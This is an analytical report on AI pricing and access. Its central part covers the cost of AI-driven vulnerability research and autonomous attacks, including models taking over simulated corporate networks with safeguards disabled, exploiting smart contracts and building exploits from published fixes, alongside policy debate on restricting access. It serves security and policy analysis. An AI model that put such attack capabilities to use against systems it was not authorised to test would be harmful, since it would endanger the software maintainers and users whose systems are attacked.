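One view is that cheap models narrow the gap between rich and poor users. AI companies generally set one price for the whole world, so people who earn less must work longer to pay for the same task. Claude Fable 5.2 costs an average of $26.54 a task on Artificial Analysis' index, which is 32 minutes' work for someone who earns $50 an hour and more than 13 hours' work for someone who earns $2 an hour. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 a task in an earlier run of the index, which is less than a minute's work for the higher earner and 22 minutes' work for the lower earner.

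When prices fall steadily, a given task eventually costs a poorer worker no more of the working day than it cost a richer one at the start. How long that takes depends on how fast prices fall. The worker on $2 an hour earns one twenty-fifth as much as the richer worker, so the price must fall 25-fold. That takes about 15 months at Roodman's average of 13-fold a year, nearly two years at the 5.3-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for science questions, and more than six years at Zhu's market-wide rate of 1.67-fold.

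The opposing view is that expensive frontier models widen the gap, because a buyer with a fixed budget falls further behind the best performance each year. Whether that does any harm depends on the work. A farmer identifying a crop disease needs only an adequate answer and loses nothing if a bank has a better model. But when two traders compete for the same profit, the one with the weaker model may get nothing. The same is true of opposing sides in a lawsuit, or of an attacker and a defender of the same network.

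In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI's impact is becoming more concentrated. They write that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2", and they built their benchmark around the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including quantitative trading, law, chip design and cybersecurity. Several of these fields are directly competitive. If they are right, rich and poor users will get similar help with everyday work, while the most expensive models will go to well-funded organizations competing with one another.

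The available spending figures are compatible with both views. Six leading Chinese AI companies, most of which sell cheap open-weight models, together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Most of the money therefore goes to the companies with the best models. But revenue understates how much cheap models are used. If the Chinese companies charge a tenth as much per token, for example, they sell about as many tokens as OpenAI and Anthropic.

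Differences in use between countries are also weak evidence, on their own, of the effect of price. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing around a third of their new functions with AI, according to Utrecht University. Americans had more money, but they also had English-language tools, fast connections and employers who encouraged AI use. The trial in Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, suggests that gaps can narrow between countries while widening within classrooms. Pupils made more than a year's normal progress in eight weeks, but the strongest pupils pulled further ahead of their classmates.

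## What AI vulnerability research costs and who can pay for it

Vulnerability research is the search for software flaws that would let someone read, change or control things they shouldn't. The researcher usually has to show that a flaw is real, often by writing an exploit, a working demonstration that uses the flaw. The software's maker can then fix it, but an attacker who finds it first can use it to break in. Unusually many studies have measured what this work costs with AI, so it is a good test of whether falling prices let almost anyone afford to solve hard problems.

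### Prices before AI

Few people can do this work well. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, grades its security tasks by how much experience they usually require. In the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the hardest grade means ten or more years of experience. Even a skilled researcher can read code for weeks without finding a serious flaw.

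The price of vulnerability research has always varied. In a 2024 study discussed below, Fang, Bindu and colleagues valued a specialist's time at $50 an hour, or about $100,000 a year. Many software makers instead pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws, ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to DARPA, the US defence research agency. But researchers earn nothing from bounties for failed searches. A researcher who spends 20 hours on each search and wins $5,000 from one in ten would average $25 an hour.

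Exploits for popular phones cost far more. In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker that supplies governments, advertised payments of $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. The price covers secrecy and exclusive use as well as labour, so it is a poor measure of what the research costs.

### Measured costs from 2024 to 2026

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) gives an early cost figure for AI. Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent 15 known flaws and their published descriptions. The agent exploited 87% of the flaws at least once in five attempts, and 40% of individual runs succeeded. A run cost $3.52 on average, so a success cost $8.80, compared with $25 for half an hour of a specialist's time. Without the descriptions, the agent exploited only one of the 15 flaws, so the $8.80 leaves out most of the research, which other people had already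 done.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, calls it the largest such competition to date. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported that each team had four hours of cloud computing. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (77%) and patched 43. DARPA also gives the success rate as 86%, apparently by dividing by the 63 challenges reported in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The teams also found 18 real flaws, one of which the software's maintainers had discovered independently.

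DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* describes this as the cost of finding and patching a flaw, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts finding a flaw and patching it as separate successes. Teams could also succeed by assessing a report or linking related results.

The $152 figure may also leave out most of the spending. The teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. Even if all seven teams had found all 54 planted flaws and made all 43 patches, they would have had only 679, and the other two kinds of success seem unlikely to make up the difference. The $82,000 alone would pay for about 540 successes, which is a more believable number. Dividing the $359,000 by the 72 different flaws found,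 planted or real, gives about $5,000 per flaw. That figure is high partly because the seven teams duplicated one another's work, but it leaves out development, for which AI companies contributed more than $1 million in model credits.

*AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, published by Anthropic in December 2025, describes one experiment in which agents searched simulated copies of recently deployed smart contracts with no known flaws. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. GPT-5 scanned all 2,849 contracts for $3,476, or $1.22 each, and found two new flaws. Each flaw cost an average of $1,738 to find and would have yielded an average of $1,847 if exploited, leaving an attacker $109 per flaw before other expenses.

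Anthropic published more cost figures in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organizations. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, the average cost per finding was at most about $330 to $560. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic noted that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. These figures exclude the time specialists spent reviewing the reports.

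That month, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute did not give a price for these attempts, but a run of 100 million tokens, the most it allowed, cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times as high, so a full run would have cost about $425. At 3 successes in 10 runs, each success would have cost about $1,400. Twenty hours of a specialist's time would cost $1,000 at $50 an hour. AI was therefore not clearly cheaper than a person for this job in April 2026, at least for a buyer who could find a specialist to hire.

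### The $168 network attack

The institute's next test, a network called Zero Energy, was much harder. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The costs and times come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

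| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | none | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |

Some headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run cost more than three times as much.

The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same result. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where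 an intruder with a foothold would. The $168 is therefore the cost of getting from a foothold to control of a hardened network with no security staff watching. It excludes the cost of breaking in and of evading human defenders.

The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. The institute did not try to establish the limit of their abilities, and it calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

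In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular also tested the model on real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones, and none in the top category, "Elite". Its complete success on one simulated network therefore does not mean that it can break into every system.

### Is there a trend?

In date order, the published costs don't fall steadily.

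| Date | Job | Result | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Exploit a known flaw from its description | 40% of runs | $8.80 per success |
| August 2025 | Find and patch flaws in real software | 54 of 70 planted flaws found | $152 per success, or $5,000 per different flaw |
| December 2025 | Find new flaws in smart contracts | 2 in 2,849 contracts | $1,738 per flaw |
| April 2026 | Find new flaws in OpenBSD | several dozen in 1,000 runs | $330 to $560 per finding |
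| April 2026 | Take over a weakly defended network | 3 of 10 runs | $1,400 per success |
| December 2026 | Take over a hardened network from a foothold | 12 of 12 runs | $168 per success |

Fitting a trend line to these figures would be meaningless because the tasks differ so much. Exploiting a published flaw in a website is far easier than finding an unknown flaw in OpenBSD, and taking over a network is a different task from either. The agents also ran on different software, with different limits on time and spending, and model capabilities changed abruptly. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

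Measuring a price trend requires holding the task fixed, and three comparisons nearly do this. On Zero Energy, the median cost fell 2.6-fold between two models that OpenAI released less than three months apart. Both models succeeded every time, so success rate doesn't distort the comparison.

The second comes from Anthropic's smart-contract study, in which the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% across four generations of Claude models released over about six months. An attacker could get 3.4 times as many successes from the same number of tokens, or about 11 times as many if the trend continued for a year. The list price of Anthropic's Opus models also fell by two-thirds during those months, so the cost per exploit would have fallen about tenfold for a buyer who moved from the oldest Opus to the newest.

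In the third comparison, the AI Security Institute looked at tasks that both an older closed model and a newer open-weight one solved every time.

| Older closed model | Cost per task | Newer open-weight model | Cost per task | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2, four months later | $6.12 | 2.5-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five months later | $0.28 | 45-fold |

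Comparing costs only on tasks that both models always solved favours the cheaper model. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even when it came out. A 100-million-token run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus, but the cheaper run did not get as far.

All three comparisons suggest that the price of a fixed security task falls quickly, perhaps at least as fast as Roodman's 13-fold average for other benchmarks. But each covers only two to four models over six months or less, too little to estimate a yearly rate.

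### Searching where most places hold nothing

Most of these tests had something to find. Someone searching real software doesn't know where the flaws are, or whether there are any, and has to confirm each report. The formula for cost per correct result extends to this case:

cost per confirmed flaw = (scan cost + share reported × checking cost) ÷ share that yields a confirmed flaw

Suppose a project has 1,000 files, five of which contain a serious flaw, and a model scans each file for $2. It flags four of the five flawed files, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, or about 50. Someone paid $50 an hour then spends two hours checking each of the 54 reports. Scanning costs $2,000 and checking costs $5,400, for a total of $7,400, or $1,850 for each of the four confirmed flaws.

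| How the project checks reports | $2 per scan | Scan 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist, with 5% false reports | $1,850 | $1,390 |
| A specialist, with 1% false reports | $850 | $390 |
| A program at $1 a report, with 5% false reports | $514 | $52 |

When a specialist checks every report, a 13-fold fall in the price of scanning lowers the total cost by only a quarter. Reducing false reports saves more. Buyers get nearly the full benefit of cheaper AI only when a program can check the result, as with formal proofs. In the smart-contract study, a simulation showed whether the exploit gained any money.

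If an outsider runs the scan and forwards every report unchecked, the project has to pay for the checking. In the first row of the table, cheaper scanning would save the outsider $1,850, but the project would still face $5,400 of work. Security experts were already concerned about a growing volume of low-quality reports at the time of DARPA's final, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Who can pay

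Many individuals can afford an attempt that costs $168, which is less than three and a half hours' pay at $50 an hour but 84 hours' pay at $2 an hour. However, an individual can't easily buy what the institute tested. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI gives only approved users the version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer security requests. Open-weight models need no approval, and their safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests. Their low price is one reason researchers increasingly worry about cheaper models as well as the most capable ones, as *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports.

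A small firm could afford to have its network tested every month, since twelve runs at $168 each would cost about $2,000 a year. Its network might take longer to test than Zero Energy, though. The firm would also need permission to use a suitable model and someone to repair whatever the model found. A firm without technical staff might end up with a list of weaknesses that it can't fix.

Many companies depend on code from volunteer software projects, but few of these projects could spend $20,000 on a search like the one Anthropic ran on OpenBSD. Sponsors can pay instead. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, involved up to $100 million in model credits, according to jc-aiwiki, which summarizes an analysis by Epoch AI. The full amount would pay for 5,000 such searches. But projects would still need people to check the reports. In the example above, checking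 54 reports takes 108 hours, which is nearly three weeks of full-time work, and a volunteer may work on the software in the evenings.

An organized criminal group could pay any of the costs in the table, so its decision to search for flaws would depend on the profit. The smart-contract search was barely worthwhile, with a profit of $109 per flaw. If the cost of finding a flaw fell 13-fold to $134 and the takings stayed the same, the profit would rise to about $1,700. A fall in price can therefore make a crime worth attempting even for groups that could always afford the tools. But the takings would probably shrink as owners and rival thieves ran the same search. Criminals do use commercial models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

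States gain least from lower prices because many could already pay specialists. A government willing to spend $7 million on one iPhone exploit could instead buy 350 searches at $20,000 each, with no guarantee of finding an equivalent exploit. AI mainly lets a rich state's staff examine more targets at once, while it may do some of the work of experts that a poorer state could not hire.

### Defenders and attackers

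Defenders have some advantages when finding vulnerabilities becomes cheap. A software maker can search its code before releasing it, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. Makers of closed software can also search source code that outsiders can't see. If AI companies give trusted defenders their best models first, those defenders can find and fix vulnerabilities before others have the same capability. This head start is useful but seems to be getting shorter. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

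Governments have started to use AI to find vulnerabilities. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) describes weekly sessions in which staff used frontier models to search the British government's public code for unknown flaws. It cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can find and fix real ones. The experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) go further and argue that established security practices can largely control the threat. Zero Energy doesn't rule this out, because it had no human defenders, and a watchful team would have time to respond to an intruder who needs 15 hours.

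Attackers benefit because they need only one unfixed flaw. Publishing a repair also reveals where the flaw was. In the 2024 study, descriptions of the flaws raised GPT-4's success rate from 7% to 87%, so users who delay an update may be in more danger after a flaw becomes public than before. In March 2026, three security leaders said that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*).

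Disclosures of severe flaws by 21 major organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, according to jc-aiwiki's summary. Epoch AI says that the increase is almost certainly due in part to easier discovery, but that more people may also have been looking. The Glasswing credits paid for much of that effort, so the rise reflects generous funding as well as better models.

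Finding more flaws creates more repair work. Suppose a flaw takes 60 days, on average, to fix after discovery. If discoveries rise 3.6-fold, as they did by May, and repairs take just as long, the backlog of known flaws will eventually rise 3.6-fold too. To keep the backlog at its old size, the average repair time would have to fall to about 17 days.

AI systems can write a repair quickly, and in DARPA's final they took an average of 45 minutes per flaw. But maintainers must check that the repair does not break anything else, and users must install it. Hospitals and factories may not be able to do that without stopping equipment. Anthropic says Project Glasswing has identified more than 10,000 serious flaws. If each took eight hours of human work, the total would be 80,000 hours, or about 40 people working for a year. The software industry could supply that many people, but the work may fall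 on the few maintainers who know the code. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, though many of the reports were recent.

Cheaper vulnerability discovery will probably help defenders most where a well-staffed company maintains the software and updates it automatically, as with web browsers. Attackers are more likely to benefit where software has no active maintainer or its users rarely install updates. Lower AI prices do little for those users, because fixes for their software are rarely written or installed.

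### Have attacks increased?

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 27 reported attacks with stated or suspected AI use in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200. It lists AI as doing some of the attack work in 79 of the 2026 cases (45%), up from 13 (16%) in 2025.

These figures count published reports, so they may have risen partly because journalists and security firms have become more interested in the subject. The total would also rise if criminals used AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, even if the overall number of attacks stayed the same. In 197 of the database's 289 attacks since 2023, AI only assisted a human. It ran 25 on its own.

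A count of all incidents would be more useful, but one widely repeated count is poorly supported. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) reproduces a social media post in which a firm called Rand Group estimates that incidents rose from 3,500 to almost 10,000 a year. The post doesn't explain what the firm counted.

Polls by Epoch AI and the research firm Ipsos in June and September 2026 showed no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident (Edelman, *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*). The polls are better evidence than counts of news reports because they don't depend on whether anyone wrote about an attack or identified the use of AI.

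But a poll of adults can miss attacks on companies and governments, which are the most likely targets of costly intrusions. People may not know that someone has stolen their data. Three months is also a short time for new tools to spread among criminals. The first poll came two months after Mythos Preview, so it can't show whether incidents had already risen by June.

Polls can also miss modest changes. If two polls each surveyed 1,000 people and 10% reported an incident in the first, the second figure would have to differ by about 2.6 percentage points to stand out from chance. Attacks through software flaws could grow considerably without causing a change that large. They accounted for 31% of the more than 22,000 breaches in Verizon's 2026 study, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). If the incidents that people experience followed the same pattern, and attacks through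 flaws rose by half while all others held steady, the share of people affected would rise only from 10% to about 11.6%.

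## How long a new capability stays expensive

A capability that only well-funded buyers can afford today will probably reach everyone else later. People who hope to use it want that to happen soon, but those who have to defend against its misuse would rather it took longer. The delay depends on how fast the price falls and on whether people can get the capability without going through the original seller.

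### From $10,000 to $100

If a price falls at a steady log rate r, the wait is:

years = ln(starting price ÷ target price) ÷ r

Suppose a task costs $10,000 when a model can first do it, and a small organization can afford $100. The price has to fall 100-fold, and the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.61. At the average rate of 13-fold a year that Roodman and Bye report, r is 2.56, so the wait is 4.61 / 2.56 = 1.8 years.

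The wait is shorter for a newly reached score, because its price falls fastest at first. If the yearly rate of decline, in natural logs, drops in a straight line from 4.32 (75-fold a year) to 1.55 (4.7-fold a year) over two years, the total log fall after t years is 4.32t − 0.69t². This reaches 4.61, a hundredfold fall in price, after 1.4 years.

| Yearly fall in price | Years to $1,000 | Years to $100 | Years to $10 |
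|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold over two years | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 13-fold | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 1.67-fold (40%) | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

The slowing rate is the best guide for a capability that has just appeared, because Roodman and Bye measured it from the date a model first reached each score. The $10 figure assumes that the rate then stays at 4.7-fold. The 13-fold average suits a buyer who wants a typical benchmark score and doesn't know when a model first reached it. Fivefold is the slow end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, so it is a sensible assumption for anyone who would be in trouble if the price fell later than expected.

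The nine-year wait comes from Zhu's hedonic index, which is useful to a statistician adjusting national spending but is a poor guide to when the cheapest adequate model will fall to $100.

Nobody has established any of these rates for agent tasks that take days, and a $10,000 task is likely to be one of those. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary, writing as Mira, expected the price of finished work, including checks, to fall much more slowly. If $1,000 of the original $10,000 pays an expert to check the work, the total can't fall to $100 unless checking gets cheaper too.

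### The price of one score on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. That December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results for a preview of o3, OpenAI's second reasoning model, on 100 unpublished puzzles.

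| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens for all 100 puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

The starting price is uncertain because OpenAI had not set a price for the preview, so ARC Prize had to use other models' prices. The larger run used 57 million tokens per puzzle, and this number stayed the same as the assumed price changed. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, that comes to $3,420, close to the original estimate of about $3,000. ARC Prize then switched to the price of o1-pro, a much more expensive model, and Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* put the new figure at possibly $30,000. The current figure of $4,560 uses o3-pro's price of $80 per million output tokens.

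By December 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could match the higher score for about $12 a puzzle. The cost fell 380-fold in a year if measured from the current estimate, 250-fold from the original estimate and 2,500-fold from the highest. All three declines are far steeper than the 75-fold rate for newly reached scores.

Most of the fall in cost came from no longer making a thousand attempts at every puzzle. The larger o3 run cost about 170 times as much as the smaller one and raised the score by 12 points. GPT-5.2 cost a little under half as much as the smaller run and beat the larger one. Judging by these three prices, the cost of matching the smaller run's 75.7% fell much less over the same year.

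ARC Prize paid people about $5 a puzzle, so GPT-5.2 still cost more than twice as much as a person. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% at a "negligible" cost per task. If that means less than $5, AI became cheaper than people at this level within 19 months of the first result. If the cost had fallen 13-fold a year, it would have taken 2.7 years to drop from $4,560 to $5.

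The case is a poor basis for a general rate. OpenAI never sold the system that set the score, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. It had also trained that system on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. Cheap specialized programs were not far behind, so someone who needed only this kind of puzzle solved might not have had to wait for the price to fall. ARC Prize notes that a combination of entries from its programming contest, all of which ran on little computing power, could score 81% on another private set of puzzles.

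### Downloading the capability

People can also get a capability by downloading an open-weight model that has it. To measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, researchers usually find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well and compare the release dates.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 on its general index of capabilities, and Epoch AI put the average at four months for January to May 2026. The lag was longer on some skills, at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026 and six to seven months in cybersecurity that October.

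The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more closely to public tests. If so, the longer figure is the better guide to real work.

A four-month lag also doesn't mean that open-weight models will match today's best model in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and the lag doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to gain the other nine points. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model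 at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. The AI Security Institute likewise cautions that its own estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

Most of these models need a server, but smaller ones run on a gaming computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090, a top-end graphics card that cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. A 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which fits on the card, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index at the time, one point more than o1 had scored less than eight months before. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be longer.

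The lag was probably still about a year in early 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released that February, has 35 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits in the card's 32. The model scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index, between OpenAI's o3-mini of January 2025 (141.6) and o3 of April 2025 (147.3). That puts it 10 to 13 months behind, though the interval around its score includes both older models. Epoch tested the version Alibaba hosts, and compressing a model to fit on a home computer can make it somewhat worse.

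### Why large developers get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability can spread quickly while the same few companies stay ahead. Their account concerns the cost of training a model rather than the price of using one. A model's performance depends on how much a developer spends on training and on how efficiently that money turns into performance:

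p = f(i)

Here i is spending, and f improves each year as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. As a result, reaching a given performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

In one scenario, three developers have fixed budgets: a leading AI company, a mid-sized firm and an individual. The leading company is the first to train a model with a new capability. Further improvements bring that capability within the mid-sized firm's budget and eventually the individual's, but by then the leading company has used the same improvements to build a better model.

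A new capability becomes affordable slowly if everyone has to train their own model. Epoch AI estimates that better methods and data make a model of given ability about three times cheaper to develop each year. Chips also improve about 1.4-fold a year, so the cost falls 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a model that first cost $100 million to train would be affordable to a firm with $1 million after 3.2 years, and to an individual with $10,000 after 6.4 years. Renting or downloading a model is much faster. Pilz and colleagues treat both as shortcuts, though a developer who rents out a model can still withdraw it. Open-weight models trail the leading models by months rather than years, largely because well-funded companies train them and then give them away.

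The lead can grow or shrink. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, so the leading companies were raising their budgets as well as gaining from efficiency. But a lead disappears once a task has no room for improvement. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a bigger budget can now barely improve on that.

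This account implies that a few large developers will usually be the first to discover dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues name two exceptions. Specialized biological models may be dangerous without being large: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3. Developers may also fail to notice a capability until after they have released the model. The paper defines the "critical period" as the time between a developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users.

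### Using the interval to prepare

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an adaptation buffer and argues that governments should use it to build defences. She counts the buffer from when forecasters can clearly see a capability coming to when the capability is widely available. If tests gave six months' warning of a new hacking ability, and open-weight models matched it four to seven months after it appeared, defenders would have 10 to 13 months to prepare.

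Toner's examples include helping operators of power grids and water systems rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these measures need no AI. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier, and Toner supports both.

The buffer is shorter for attackers with more money. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 when a closed model can first carry it out, and the price follows the slowing path. After six months it costs about $1,400. If an open-weight model can carry it out at that price, a criminal gang can start then, while someone with $100 has to wait another ten months.

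One objection is that large institutions can't change in a few months. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's point applies to software that updates itself, but much less to a hospital with old equipment. Even good fixes can help attackers if they reach users slowly. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped.

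Toner concedes much of this, including that several threats might arrive at once and that someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She argues only that preparation is a better use of effort than trying to withhold a capability forever. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes the milder case that adaptation complements controls on what models can do.

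Defenders may also hope to rely on their better models. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model could find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. They are less hopeful about biology, because even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

### Restricting access

The case for restricting a capability is strongest if defenders cannot catch up. More time to prepare would then help little, and Pilz and colleagues say governments may have to stop the capability from spreading. The AI Security Institute says users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and keep private copies that no one monitors.

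Toner argues against a strategy of keeping dangerous models from malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding models against theft and building in safeguards. The objection is based on the falling cost of a fixed capability. By analogy, if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even real nuclear controls, which had a physical bottleneck, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

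A temporary restriction avoids most of this objection. If open-weight developers held back a dangerous model for six months, a lag of four to seven months would become 10 to 13, roughly doubling the time for repairs. Toner favours delays of this kind and suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want little more than that.

Getting every capable developer to comply is difficult. Chinese companies make several of the leading open-weight models, and an American rule would not bind them at home. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but, so far, no open ones. Restrictions on closed models alone, such as those on Claude Mythos, protect defenders only until an open-weight model catches up. Extending the rules to open-weight models would also hinder defenders, since Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect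 itself during a breach.

### Rules based on training computation

Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Regulators can estimate that number before anyone has tested the model, and it used to track capability fairly well. The access effect weakens this link. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 and scores 126 on the general index. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scores 148. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that GPT-4 exceeds and the higher-scoring Kimi K2.5 does not.

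A lower threshold would cover both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²².

Ord raised two further problems, which Ruiloba Portilla examined for the institute. A developer could train a model below the threshold and let it reason for longer, or use long reasoning to produce better training data for another model of the same size.

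The evidence on longer reasoning is partly reassuring. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training computation tenfold requires about 25 times as much computation per question, although the token counts given for GPQA Diamond imply only 14 times. Either figure makes staying below the line expensive at first, but if the price of running models falls 13-fold a year, in 12 to 15 months the longer answers will cost what the short ones do today. The firmer protection is that extra reasoning stops helping after a point, so the smaller model can't reach the highest scores at any price.

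There is less evidence on the second problem because companies don't disclose how they produce their training data. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the conditions for this problem exist, since models are getting smaller and cheaper to run, but concludes that thresholds remain useful for now.

Another reason to keep watching large computing centres, according to Pilz and colleagues, is that these centres determine how many copies of a model can run, as well as how good it is. Someone with a dangerous model and one graphics card can do less damage than someone with the same model and a data centre.

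Whether a threshold works also depends on its purpose. Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced systems can set a high threshold and raise it as the leaders spend more. One that wants to control a particular danger has to keep lowering the threshold as better methods reduce the computation needed. If that amount falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations has to drop to about 3.7 × 10²³ within three years, where it would also cover many harmless models from much smaller developers.
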